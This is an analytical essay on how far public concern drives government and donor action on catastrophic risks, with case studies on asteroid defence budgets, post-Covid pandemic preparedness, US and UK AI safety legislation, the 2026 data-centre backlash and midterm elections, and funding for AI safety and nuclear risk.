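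An increase of 1.2% is small. The 406 bills average about twelve a year, so it would take roughly seven protests to get one more bill. The count also gives a minor amendment the same weight as a major law, which is why Giugni preferred to measure spending. And some laws attributed to protests may have passed without them. A review of *Social Protest and Policy Change*, Giugni's earlier book on the same movements, points out that the events that provoke protest also create other pressures for new policies. An oil spill, for example, can lead to protests and also prompt legislators to act directly.

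Studies that cover more issues find weaker effects from protest. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020), in *The public, the protester, and the bill*, examined Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States over almost forty years. When more people named an issue as the country's most important problem, more of the laws that followed dealt with it. Protest had no effect of its own except on social welfare, and it strengthened the effect of public priorities only on a few issues close to daily life, such as education, housing and unemployment. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* examined fourteen waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, including some about the environment. They generally produced a lot of internet activity but had minimal effects on other outcomes, such as votes and policies.

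Protest probably helps a popular cause by making legislators notice it, at least in domestic politics. But the effect is small and depends on the public already caring about the issue, so a march against a danger that most people rarely think about would achieve little.

### Asteroids: a small budget that grew quietly

Asteroids have never prompted mass protests. Six in ten Americans say that monitoring asteroids that might hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA, according to a 2023 Pew Research Center poll quoted in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). But Pew asked people to judge NASA's tasks, so the poll doesn't show how they rank asteroids against issues such as healthcare. There is little sign that asteroid monitoring affects how anyone votes.

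Astronomers and a few members of Congress led the push for asteroid surveys. An asteroid passed close to Earth in 1989, and Congress ordered a study the following year. A comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and members of the House asked for a survey of large asteroids. In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the nearby asteroids and comets at least a kilometre wide within ten years, which NASA did. In 2005 Congress extended the task to objects at least 140 metres wide, with a deadline of 2020.

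The second mandate came without funding. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) gives the budget figures that followed, in millions of dollars. DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, was a spacecraft that crashed into an asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Received | Of which DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | – |
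| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | – |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | – |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | – |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | – |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 |

Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, which lobbies for this spending, doesn't think public alarm explains the growth. The case for looking for asteroids was the same in 2011 as in 2005, but NASA's plan for its astronauts had changed. The Obama administration cancelled a programme to return them to the Moon and decided to send them to an asteroid. NASA therefore needed to find a suitable one, and in its budget request for 2011 it gave this as a reason for spending more on the search. In its request for 2014, NASA asked to double the money again, because it now wanted to drag a small asteroid into orbit around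 the Moon for astronauts to visit.

Local interests helped with the next increase. Congress began funding DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was because a Maryland laboratory was to manage the mission. The laboratory had nearly finished building another spacecraft and had no planetary mission to follow it. By 2019, DART made up more than 60% of the planetary defence budget. Funding for finding asteroids had grown much more slowly and had fallen the year before.

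### Films, a meteor and a near miss

Events that made the public think about asteroids had little visible effect on this budget. The films *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* drew large audiences in 1998, the year NASA started its survey programme, but funding then stayed between $3 million and $5 million for about twelve years. The 1998 mandate itself resulted from a decade of near misses and lobbying by scientists, so the films had little to do with that either.

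In February 2013 a meteor 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* says the explosion "galvanized interest" in the threat. It may have, and NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office three years later. But the White House had decided to double the asteroid search budget for 2014 before the explosion. Congress could have added more, but it gave NASA exactly what NASA requested in each of the next three budgets.

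The 2005 law is more likely to have mattered. The NASA Office of Inspector General has said that NASA rapidly scaled up its search in response, though five years of budgets at about $4 million make "rapidly" doubtful. Still, the law gave NASA an official duty to look for asteroids, which managers could cite when they later wanted money for astronauts.

By about 2023 the whole programme cost roughly $200 million a year, according to The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*. Its next large project, an infrared space telescope called NEO Surveyor, should find most of the asteroids that Congress wants found. The telescope repeatedly lost out on funding to missions with more scientific value. The administration once proposed cutting its funding by $130 million, and National Space Society's *Prominent Space Organizations Join in Support of NASA's NEO Surveyor Asteroid-Finder* describes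 how two societies of space enthusiasts lobbied Congress to restore the money. A House committee later voted to add $55 million, bringing the telescope's funding to $94.9 million, according to National Space Society's *The Urgently Needed NEO Surveyor Spacecraft to Detect Dangerous Asteroids*. The shortage still delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

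An asteroid called 2024 YR4 was briefly in the news in early 2025, when astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 at more than 1%, as The Space Review recounts. The figure kept rising until further observations ruled out an impact. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city but far too small to end humanity. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* reports that members of Congress discussed the scare at a hearing a few months later, along with the Trump administration's proposal to cut NASA's science budget, which pays for planetary defence, by 47%. Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026. Its members had many reasons to protect NASA's science missions, so the decision is weak evidence that the asteroid scare influenced the budget.

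NASA's quiet approach to finding asteroids has been slow. By April 2025 it had found about 45% of those wider than 140 metres, up from 40% in January 2019, and it was five years past its deadline for finding 90%. In May 2025 the planetary defence office still had only one full-time civil servant overseeing it. A worried public might have got the telescope launched sooner. The next test comes in April 2029, when Apophis, an asteroid larger than the Empire State Building, will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth and be visible to the naked eye. The inspectors describe this as a chance to build goodwill for NASA. They also note that the administration's 2026 budget proposed ending a mission NASA was considering sending to meet the asteroid.

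### Pandemics after Covid-19

Unlike extinction risks, Covid-19 was a disaster that Americans had experienced together. Everyone knew about it, and almost everyone had lost something to it. Gilens and colleagues also found that most Americans preferred disaster prevention to relief. If wide concern were enough to produce preparedness spending, we should have seen that spending in the years after 2020.

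In September 2021, the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and protective equipment, and early warning of new diseases. The whole plan would have cost about 3% as much as the $1.9 trillion relief law Congress had passed six months earlier. Supporters hoped to start funding it through the administration's large social spending bill, but the Senate never passed that bill, and the smaller law that replaced it in August 2022 included no money for the plan.

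President Biden again requested money, $88.2 billion in his 2023 budget, but Congress didn't provide it. In December 2022 Congress did pass reforms that included a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. It had similarly created a duty on asteroids in 2005 and left the funding for later. In 2023 Congress let parts of the country's main law on preparing for health emergencies expire.

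The United States has since given up some of what remained. In August 2025 the health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. Two of the first Covid-19 vaccines used mRNA technology, which is especially useful against a new virus because it allows vaccines to be developed quickly. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization.

In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics, after more than three years of negotiation. Diplomats and health ministries drove it more than public demand did. Some of the loudest public attention came from opponents who feared that the agreement would let the WHO impose lockdowns, although the text rules this out. The members also postponed one of the hardest decisions, how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines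 developed from them, and no government could sign until they had settled it.

Several things kept Americans' concern about pandemics from leading to funding for preparedness. People were worried about the pandemic they were living through, and many wanted to stop thinking about it once it eased. By 2022, rising prices had replaced it as a political priority. Americans also disagreed bitterly about masks, closures and vaccines, which made anything to do with pandemics look partisan. Prevention was still more popular than relief in 2023, so people hadn't turned against preparing for disasters in general, but they had stopped pressing for it, if they ever had.

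### Concern, cost and opposition

Governments acted on asteroids without wide public concern, while wide concern about pandemics and nuclear war wasn't enough to make them fund preparedness or freeze the arms race. But the public approved of the asteroid programme, even though few people cared strongly, so NASA could ask for more money without expecting objections. The case therefore doesn't show that a government will pay for something the public dislikes.

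The programme was also cheap. NASA received $157 million for it in 2019, less than 50 cents per American, and no industry or foreign government stood to lose from it. The pandemic plan of 2021 would have cost at least forty times as much per year. The Freeze needed both the president and the Soviet Union to give up weapons they wanted. Officials who want to spend a few million dollars can look for an ally inside an agency or a laboratory that needs work, but it is much harder to find tens of billions of dollars or overrule a president that way.

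Public concern seems to matter more as cost and opposition grow, though in these cases it mostly got governments to start acting. Arms talks began sooner, and a pandemic plan reached Congress. We can't separate the effects of concern, cost and opposition using three cases, because all three factors differed from case to case. A better test would be an expensive measure with strong public demand and no organised opposition, but none of the cases includes one.

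## Has public fear of AI changed laws and elections?

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans wanted tighter control of AI, but Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most powerful systems. California and New York had passed such laws, though before public alarm peaked. Public opinion had its clearest effect on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Voters in dozens of towns and counties turned against them in November, and some politicians who had welcomed them changed their minds.

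It is harder for the public to influence AI regulation than asteroid policy, because rich companies stand to lose money from AI regulation. But it is easier than winning a Nuclear Freeze, because a government can make its own companies test their products without needing a foreign rival to agree.

### California and New York

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required companies to test whether any AI model that cost over $100 million to train could help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, and to be able to shut the model down. Its supporters commissioned polls that found large majorities in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned one that found more voters against it than for it. Most of the voters polled had probably never heard of SB 1047 and were judging the pollster's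 description of it.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed it. Newsom risked little with the veto, because hardly any Californians would have voted for or against him over the bill.

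A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't specify which tests they must run. Experts he had appointed after the veto had recommended similar rules, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

The bill Newsom signed required less of AI companies than the one he vetoed, and fewer companies fought it. Public support can't explain the different outcomes, because Americans already favoured regulating AI by wide margins in 2023. This fits the evidence from other policies, where organised opposition mattered more than a ten-point rise in public support.

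New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. State assembly member Alex Bores wrote it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

These two laws come closer than any others in the United States to addressing extinction, and specialists influenced them more than voters did. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a 2023 warning from scientists and executives about extinction from AI, backed SB 1047 through its lobbying arm. Popularity may still have helped, since a governor takes less risk by signing a bill that people like. But there is little sign that the public demanded these laws. Its support mostly made them politically safe to pass, much as it did with spending on asteroids.

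### Stopping a ban on state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes Democratic senator Chris Murphy's explanation: "People want AI, but they want to be protected from abuse." Supporters tried again later that year, and NOTUS reports that both attempts failed because members of both parties opposed them.

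The Senate was less united than the 99 votes suggest. Senators had been negotiating a shorter ban until the night before, and when the deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it. State officials in both parties had also lobbied to keep their own powers. Public opinion favored removing the ban, but so did governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups, and senators may have been responding to them rather than to the public.

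The public's side, which wanted AI regulated, also had the easier task in 2025, because it only needed to stop a change and passing laws in Washington is difficult. That difficulty will help the companies whenever Congress considers a federal safety law.

The dispute over state AI laws continued after the Senate vote. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, which did not need Senate approval, directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

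### Popular rules and unwilling governments

In September 2026 Trump was still refusing to impose binding rules on AI companies, although a large majority of Americans wanted these companies to meet independent safety standards. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

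The accord may have been a response to public alarm. It promises roughly what poll respondents wanted, but compliance is voluntary. Trump also had other reasons to want it. AI systems had been involved in a series of hacks that year, and the head of Anthropic had called for slower development a couple of weeks earlier. Still, a voluntary accord is what one would expect from "loud but noisy" politics.

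Trump did not become more cautious after his party lost the midterm elections that November. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes him as saying that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would turn down the riches it brings.

Britain has done no better than America, even though its political system has far fewer points at which a bill can be vetoed. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won a large majority, and in that July's King's Speech, which lists a government's plans, the new government said it would look for suitable legislation. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2025, 72% of the British public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Yet a government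 update on AI in September 2026 listed no bill on the most powerful models.

Ministers wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with Trump, and they could delay the bill because few British voters were waiting for it. A manifesto promise evidently commits a government far less than a bill or a cabinet decision.

### Data centres

Americans turned against data centres quickly. Brookings (2026) cites a Heatmap poll from September 2025 that found the public evenly split, with 44% in support. An Annenberg poll put opposition at 49% in early 2026, and PBS reports that it had reached 61% by the summer. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed a data centre in their own community, including 52% of Republicans.

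Politicians have noticed voters' opposition to data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter" of AI development. In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The committee that runs Republican campaigns for the US Senate warned that the issue was a serious liability for Jon Husted, its candidate in Ohio.

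In this case officials followed a change in public opinion, which makes it the best recent example of responsiveness on AI. It also shows that officials can make a pledge without fully carrying it out. After Abbott's announcement, the campaign group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state then had to switch off an automatic system.

In November the side against development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centres. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped get them built. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review such projects. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these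 votes.

The places that voted were not typical. Twenty-one of the contests were in Ohio, which has over 200 data centres, and a question is more likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours light regulation, points out that the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Because a referendum bypasses politicians, these results can't show whether politicians listen to voters. Voters have similarly approved flood defences on the ballot without rewarding presidents for building them.

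It is harder to tell how much the votes reflect concern about existential risk. When people explained their opposition in their own words in a survey reported in Talking Points Memo, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry. One person in this group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which is fairly close to a worry about catastrophe. Most of the others were worried about tangible effects on their surroundings or their bills.

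General dislike of AI seems to add to these complaints. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. A Talking Points Memo piece treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as distinct kinds of hostility towards AI. Both accounts could be true, since someone may dislike AI for several reasons and object to a data centre because it is the only part of the industry nearby.

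Local bans on data centres could reduce the risk of extinction if they limited computing power enough to slow AI development. But companies can build elsewhere, and the Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Moving a data centre from Ohio to Malaysia solves an Ohio town's problem with noise and water, but a dangerous AI model would threaten Ohio from either place.

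### Did AI decide votes?

Exit polls in November seemed to show that public fear of AI had changed the elections. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC News poll said AI would harm society more than it would help, according to an NDTV Profit article on the AI industry's election spending. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News also found in its own exit poll that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

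Other pollsters found that almost nobody based their vote on AI. Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. The Cato Institute cites two more polls with similar results.

| Poll | What voters judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | How much the issue mattered to their vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
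| CBS News exit poll | Whether data centres were a major factor | Over half |
| Gallup | The importance of 11 issues | AI and data centres came 10th |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% AI |
| New York Times/Siena | The most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% AI and data centres |

The polls are consistent, because a voter can call many issues crucial but name only one as the most important. According to the Cato Institute, AI ranked last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. So although 56% of voters said AI or data centres mattered a lot to them, even more said so about the other issues.

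It also isn't clear what those voters had in mind. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the NBC question as being about data centres, but the Cato Institute and MeriTalk say it covered AI as well. If it did, the 56% combines people who fear losing control of AI with people who fear a higher electricity bill, and there is no way to tell how many are in each group.

The CNN exit poll adds little to the evidence that AI didn't matter, because it probably didn't offer AI as an answer. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) lists voters' top concerns as the economy (39%), democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%), which add up to 100%.

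An issue that drives 1% of votes can matter in a close race. If those voters would otherwise have split evenly between the parties, but three-quarters of them choose the candidate who is tougher on AI, she gains half a percentage point on her opponent. That is enough to decide a few seats, but far too little to explain how Democrats won in Texas.

The researchers in Talking Points Memo think the effect was larger. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. Opponents remained more likely to back Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits. But by August Trump was praising data centres and Democrats were attacking them. Voters who had turned against Trump because of prices might have turned against his data centres as well. The survey would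 then show the same link even if data centres hadn't changed any votes.

Campaigners have drawn stronger conclusions. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll for Climate Power, which campaigned against data centres throughout the election season, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. An earlier Navigator Research poll found the parties about level on AI, with 23% of Americans trusting Democrats more and 25% Republicans. Democrats may well have gained ground between the two polls, but being the preferred party on an issue wins few votes if people are voting on other issues.

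### A bad year for Republicans

Most voters were voting about something other than AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in an election that CBS News (2026) called "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". CBS also found that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. Only 38% of voters in CNN's exit poll approved of Trump. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups* (2026) reports that about seven in ten people under 30 in the AP Voter Poll of over 100,000 voters backed the Democrat in their House race, after splitting roughly evenly in the 2024 presidential election.

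A swing this large makes almost any Democratic position look like a winning one. Gina Hinojosa promised to halt the construction of data centres and beat Abbott in Texas. Sherrod Brown attacked Husted's support for tax breaks for data-centre developers and took his Senate seat in Ohio. But both Democrats would have benefited from the swing even if they had never mentioned data centres.

Abbott, a Republican, lost, but Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, was re-elected. Both governors had become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, thought Abbott might have done better if he had acted earlier and more firmly, but found it hard to say that he would have won, given the size of the defeat.

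It would be more informative to compare Republicans who defended data centres with Republicans in similar districts who opposed them. If the defenders lost noticeably more votes, the national swing couldn't explain the difference. The results reported in November don't include this comparison.

### Money for and against regulation

The industry and its critics tried to influence the election through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot donate to candidates or coordinate with them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a network called Leading the Future, which favors light federal regulation. Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety funded a rival network, Public First, which favors stricter rules.

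| Network | Spent | Candidates for Congress | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | At least 41 |

NDTV Profit's figures suggest that at least 85% of candidates with money from opponents of AI regulation won, compared with 59% of those with money from its supporters. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when the article appeared. Yet Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

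Neither the figures nor Carson's remark is good evidence of what voters wanted, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help, and eight who each have a 40% chance, it can expect about 41 winners even if its money changes nothing. Public First's lower success rate could mean that voters disliked its candidates, or that more of its candidates were in hard races.

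The primaries, in which each party picks its candidates, had already shown that a group's winning record is weak evidence of what voters want on AI regulation. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed by then had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still undecided. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one. Voters are very unlikely to have been demanding both light and strict regulation, but both networks were good at picking candidates who were already likely to win.

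Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into her race, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But the losing candidates the Daily Caller names were all Republicans, so the national swing against Republicans could also explain their defeats.

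It can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns against the AI industry, spent over $1 million to oppose him. Gomez may have lost for purely local reasons, and one race is weak evidence, but an effect of AI on voting would be easiest to see among candidates like him.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan in June. NDTV Profit reports that $15 million was spent for him and $8 million against him. Other estimates of the spending for him are $19 million (Fortune, 2026) and $13.2 million (HR NEWS, a newsletter, 2026). On any of these estimates, groups that favour AI safety spent much more to elect Bores than the industry spent to defeat him.

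Bores lost to Micah Lasher, about 39% to 35%. The industry's network could claim a success, but Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Lasher distanced himself from the industry, telling both AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Bores had been far behind when Leading the Future made him its first target in 2025, and Weigel thought the attack had helped him. The race doesn't show that voters reject AI regulation, or that they will elect someone for writing it.

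### Did public hostility scare off the money?

The industry's donors seem to have become more cautious after that primary. According to an Intercept analysis of official spending records from late October, reported by HR NEWS, the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, including about $2.3 million on competitive races, although it had $34 million in the bank.

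The Intercept attributes this retreat to the public's dislike of data centres and AI. If so, public opinion reduced the influence of an organised interest. That matters because interest groups are the only force whose effect on American policy Gilens and Page measured with some confidence. But a lobby can have good reasons to spend on safe seats regardless of public opinion. A congressman who is sure to win will be in office to take its calls, and supporting him costs less than rescuing a candidate who is losing.

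Some of the donors' decisions are easier to trace. Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation after the Bores race, following what NDTV Profit describes as massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, an investor and the only Democrat among the network's named donors, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. The pressure on Brockman came from a few thousand employees his company can't easily replace, not from the electorate, which supports the view that the opinions of a small, influential group can matter more than those of the wider public.

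The money also bought less loyalty than its donors might have hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. He then backed state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. He could be right even if very few people base their votes on AI, as long as politicians believe that they might.

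### Which fears politicians answered

According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), bipartisan measures such as protecting children online probably have the best chance of becoming federal law in the Congress that meets in January 2027. Parents are easily alarmed, and few politicians would campaign against protecting children. Valerie Foushee, one of the Democrats Public First helped re-elect, put regulating chatbots first when she described her plans.

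Democratic leaders on the committees that write tax law want to reduce the tax advantages for data centre developers. Towns, counties and at least one governor have already acted. Politicians have responded faster to fear of data centres than to other fears about AI, probably because constituents could ask them to stop a specific building.

Fear of losing work to AI is common, but politicians have offered little in response. Mamo heard a lot of it from young union members in Michigan. At a discussion after the election, he admitted that he didn't think policymakers had a robust set of answers yet. He mentioned training and possible rules on layoffs caused by AI, though such rules would be hard to enforce because an employer can always give another reason.

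Politicians now talk about AI causing human extinction, which they rarely did before. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used his victory speech to attack technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that their own product could wipe out humanity. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building such a system and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. But Ossoff won easily in a good year for Democrats, and his attack on billionaires also appeals to voters who don't fear extinction.

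The proposals that most directly address these fears stop short of a ban. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before companies release a model, and mandatory incident reporting. Leading House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Persily argued after the election that existing liability law could deal with some of AI's harms but would be inadequate for an existential risk, and he also favoured testing before release.

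Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's consent. Public pressure has often won steps short of legislation, as when the Freeze pushed Reagan's administration into arms talks. Passing laws will be harder because most need 60 votes in the Senate, which will require Republican support, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded reporters of the 60-vote requirement within days of the election. Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether to license AI companies, make them liable for harm or tax them.

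Cantwell's audits are close to the independent safety standards that most Americans say they want. If Republican senators who face re-election in 2028 vote for the audits against Trump's wishes, their votes will be better evidence of the public's influence than anything that happened in November. They will have given up something to side with voters, which Democrats running against an unpopular president never had to do.

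## Do the donors who pay for work on existential risk follow the public?

Donors mostly don't follow the public. When Rethink Priorities polled Americans in April 2023 on the most likely cause of human extinction, about ten times as many chose nuclear war as chose AI. Yet private donors spend about twelve times as much on AI safety as on nuclear risk. A few very rich people provide most of this money, and some of them took the danger from AI seriously years before most of the public had heard of it.

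But donors do respond to the public mood to some extent. In 1984, soon after the Nuclear Freeze campaign peaked, 75 foundations were funding work on international security, compared with only 25 ten years later.

### Who pays

The fullest list of donors to AI safety is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a website for funding AI safety projects keeps up to date. Its figures from 1 November 2026, many of them best guesses, are in millions of dollars:

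| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
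| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided 72% of the 2025 total and should provide 54% in 2026. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient's grantmakers expect about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone in 2026, according to *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants and about $5 million of Lightcone Commons' first round, so the couple's share is nearer 56%.

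These shares are rough. Some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another, and the OpenAI Foundation hasn't yet published a list of its AI grants. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62%.

Biosecurity gets much less. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $65 million in grants for it in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money came mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn until Moskovitz joined him in 2026, gave about $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* estimates that 86% of this went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

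Nuclear risk gets the least private money, about $45 million a year worldwide, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*. Less than half of that pays for the work most relevant to preventing a catastrophe. But the US government spends about $2.3 billion a year on civilian programmes such as arms control and nuclear safeguards, roughly fifty times what donors give.

Governments also pay for some research on AI safety, often together with donors and companies. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend, awarded over £27 million (about $36 million) to more than 60 projects in its first round. Based on figures in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the fund.

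### Money that came before the public

Donors were paying for AI safety long before there was much public concern to follow. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* quotes estimates that spending was about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019. The two estimates come from different organisations and may not cover the same things, but spending clearly grew fast. Several years later, only about 7% of Americans named AI when the Existential Risk Observatory asked them what could cause human extinction.

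The growth in funding since 2024 is weaker evidence that donors act independently of the public. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The head of its AI and biosecurity grants gives several reasons for the increase, including rapid progress in AI, the revenue of AI companies and their own daily use of the technology, but doesn't mention public opinion. Those developments probably also alarmed the public, though, so we would expect public concern and donations to rise together even if neither affected the other.

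A donor can lose a fortune for reasons that have little to do with the public's view of a risk. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund promised well over $100 million in grants, many of them for AI safety and biosecurity. That November his exchange, FTX, collapsed because of his fraud, and the fund's staff resigned. The field lost one of its biggest donors in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT and the public began to pay attention to AI.

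Some donors may even give less to a danger *because* the public worries about it. Longview Philanthropy describes its role as paying for work that governments "cannot or will not do themselves". If public fear of pandemics led Congress to spend an extra billion dollars on monitoring for new viruses, a donor's million would make less difference there, and she might move it to a danger that frightened fewer people. This could explain part of the gap between donors' spending on AI and on nuclear war, since governments were already spending billions on nuclear war.

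### Why the MacArthur Foundation left

The MacArthur Foundation was one of the largest donors to work on nuclear risk for about forty years. It gave $460 million over three decades and another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. At the end of 2020 it decided to give a last $30 million and then stop. It kept to that plan after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Two of its officers, Kalionzes and Schlater, report in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* that it made its final grant decisions in June 2022.

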